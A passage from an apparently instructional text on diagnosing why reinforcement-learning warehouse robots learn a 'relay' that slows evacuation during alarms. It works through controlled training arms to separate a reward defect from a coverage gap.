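| Adding situations removes the strategy, correcting the reward does not | A coverage gap |
| Only both changes together remove it | Both faults, with each repair depending on the other |
| Either change removes it, but neutral changes do not | Either repair is enough, so the cause remains open |
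| Neutral changes remove it too | A fragile strategy; no evidence for either fault |
| Nothing removes it | A simulator flaw, or changes that missed the cause |
| It is rare from scratch but survives a transplant into new runs | A stable strategy that training seldom finds |
| It disappears after a transplant under the original conditions | A passing stage, or a strategy that noise can dislodge |

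The first two rows assume that the added situations occur often enough to affect learning. If they don't, a coverage gap will look like a reward defect.

### From first sighting to verdict

Suppose a team sees the robots' relay in one training run. In a simulated alarm, the robot in the doorway delays the others, and the group takes 40 seconds to leave. The team writes down its rule for recognising a relay, then trains 20 new groups, each from a different seed. Twelve groups learn the relay and eight take turns.

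Before changing anything, the team tests the saved policies with and without an alarm. Deliveries stop during an alarm and resume only after all the robots have left.

| | Boxes without an alarm | Boxes with an alarm | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 60 | 20 | 40 seconds |
| Turn-taking | 50 | 45 | 15 seconds |

If a share $\alpha$ of episodes has an alarm, the relay earns $60 - 40\alpha$ on average and turn-taking earns $50 - 5\alpha$. The relay earns more until alarms reach 29% of episodes. Real alarms are far rarer, so the relay would earn more under the current reward even if training matched the warehouse exactly. The designer would give up ten boxes for a clear exit, which suggests that the reward is defective. Training also has no alarms, so there is a coverage gap too.

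The team adds alarms to 5% of episodes. The relay now earns 58 on average and turn-taking 49.75, so a penalty for leaving late must exceed $(58 - 49.75)/0.05 = 165$ boxes to make turn-taking the better strategy. The team sets the penalty at 300 boxes and applies it when any robot is still inside after 20 seconds. It then trains the other three arms with the same 20 seeds.

| Arm | Runs with a relay |
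|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 of 20 |
| Penalty only | 12 of 20 |
| Alarms only | 11 of 20 |
| Penalty and alarms | 1 of 20 |

Without alarms the penalty never applies, so the second arm repeats the first. The combined arm differs clearly from the arm with alarms alone ($p = 0.001$), so the penalty matters once there are alarms. Poor training cannot explain why the relay disappears in the combined arm, because groups there still shelve about 50 boxes in ordinary episodes and doubling the training time does not bring the relay back. The interruptions cannot explain it either, because 13 of 20 groups learn the relay in a neutral arm where a bell interrupts 5% of episodes but nobody has to leave.

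The team then starts 20 runs from the weights of a relay group, with exploration restored to its early level. Under the original conditions, 19 keep the relay, but only two do with the penalty and alarms. The relay is therefore stable under the original reward, and the eight turn-taking groups probably never found it.

The team concludes that the reward undervalued a clear exit and that training never tested one. Chance determined which groups discovered the relay. The team keeps both changes and inspects the one remaining relay group to learn why the penalty did not work there.
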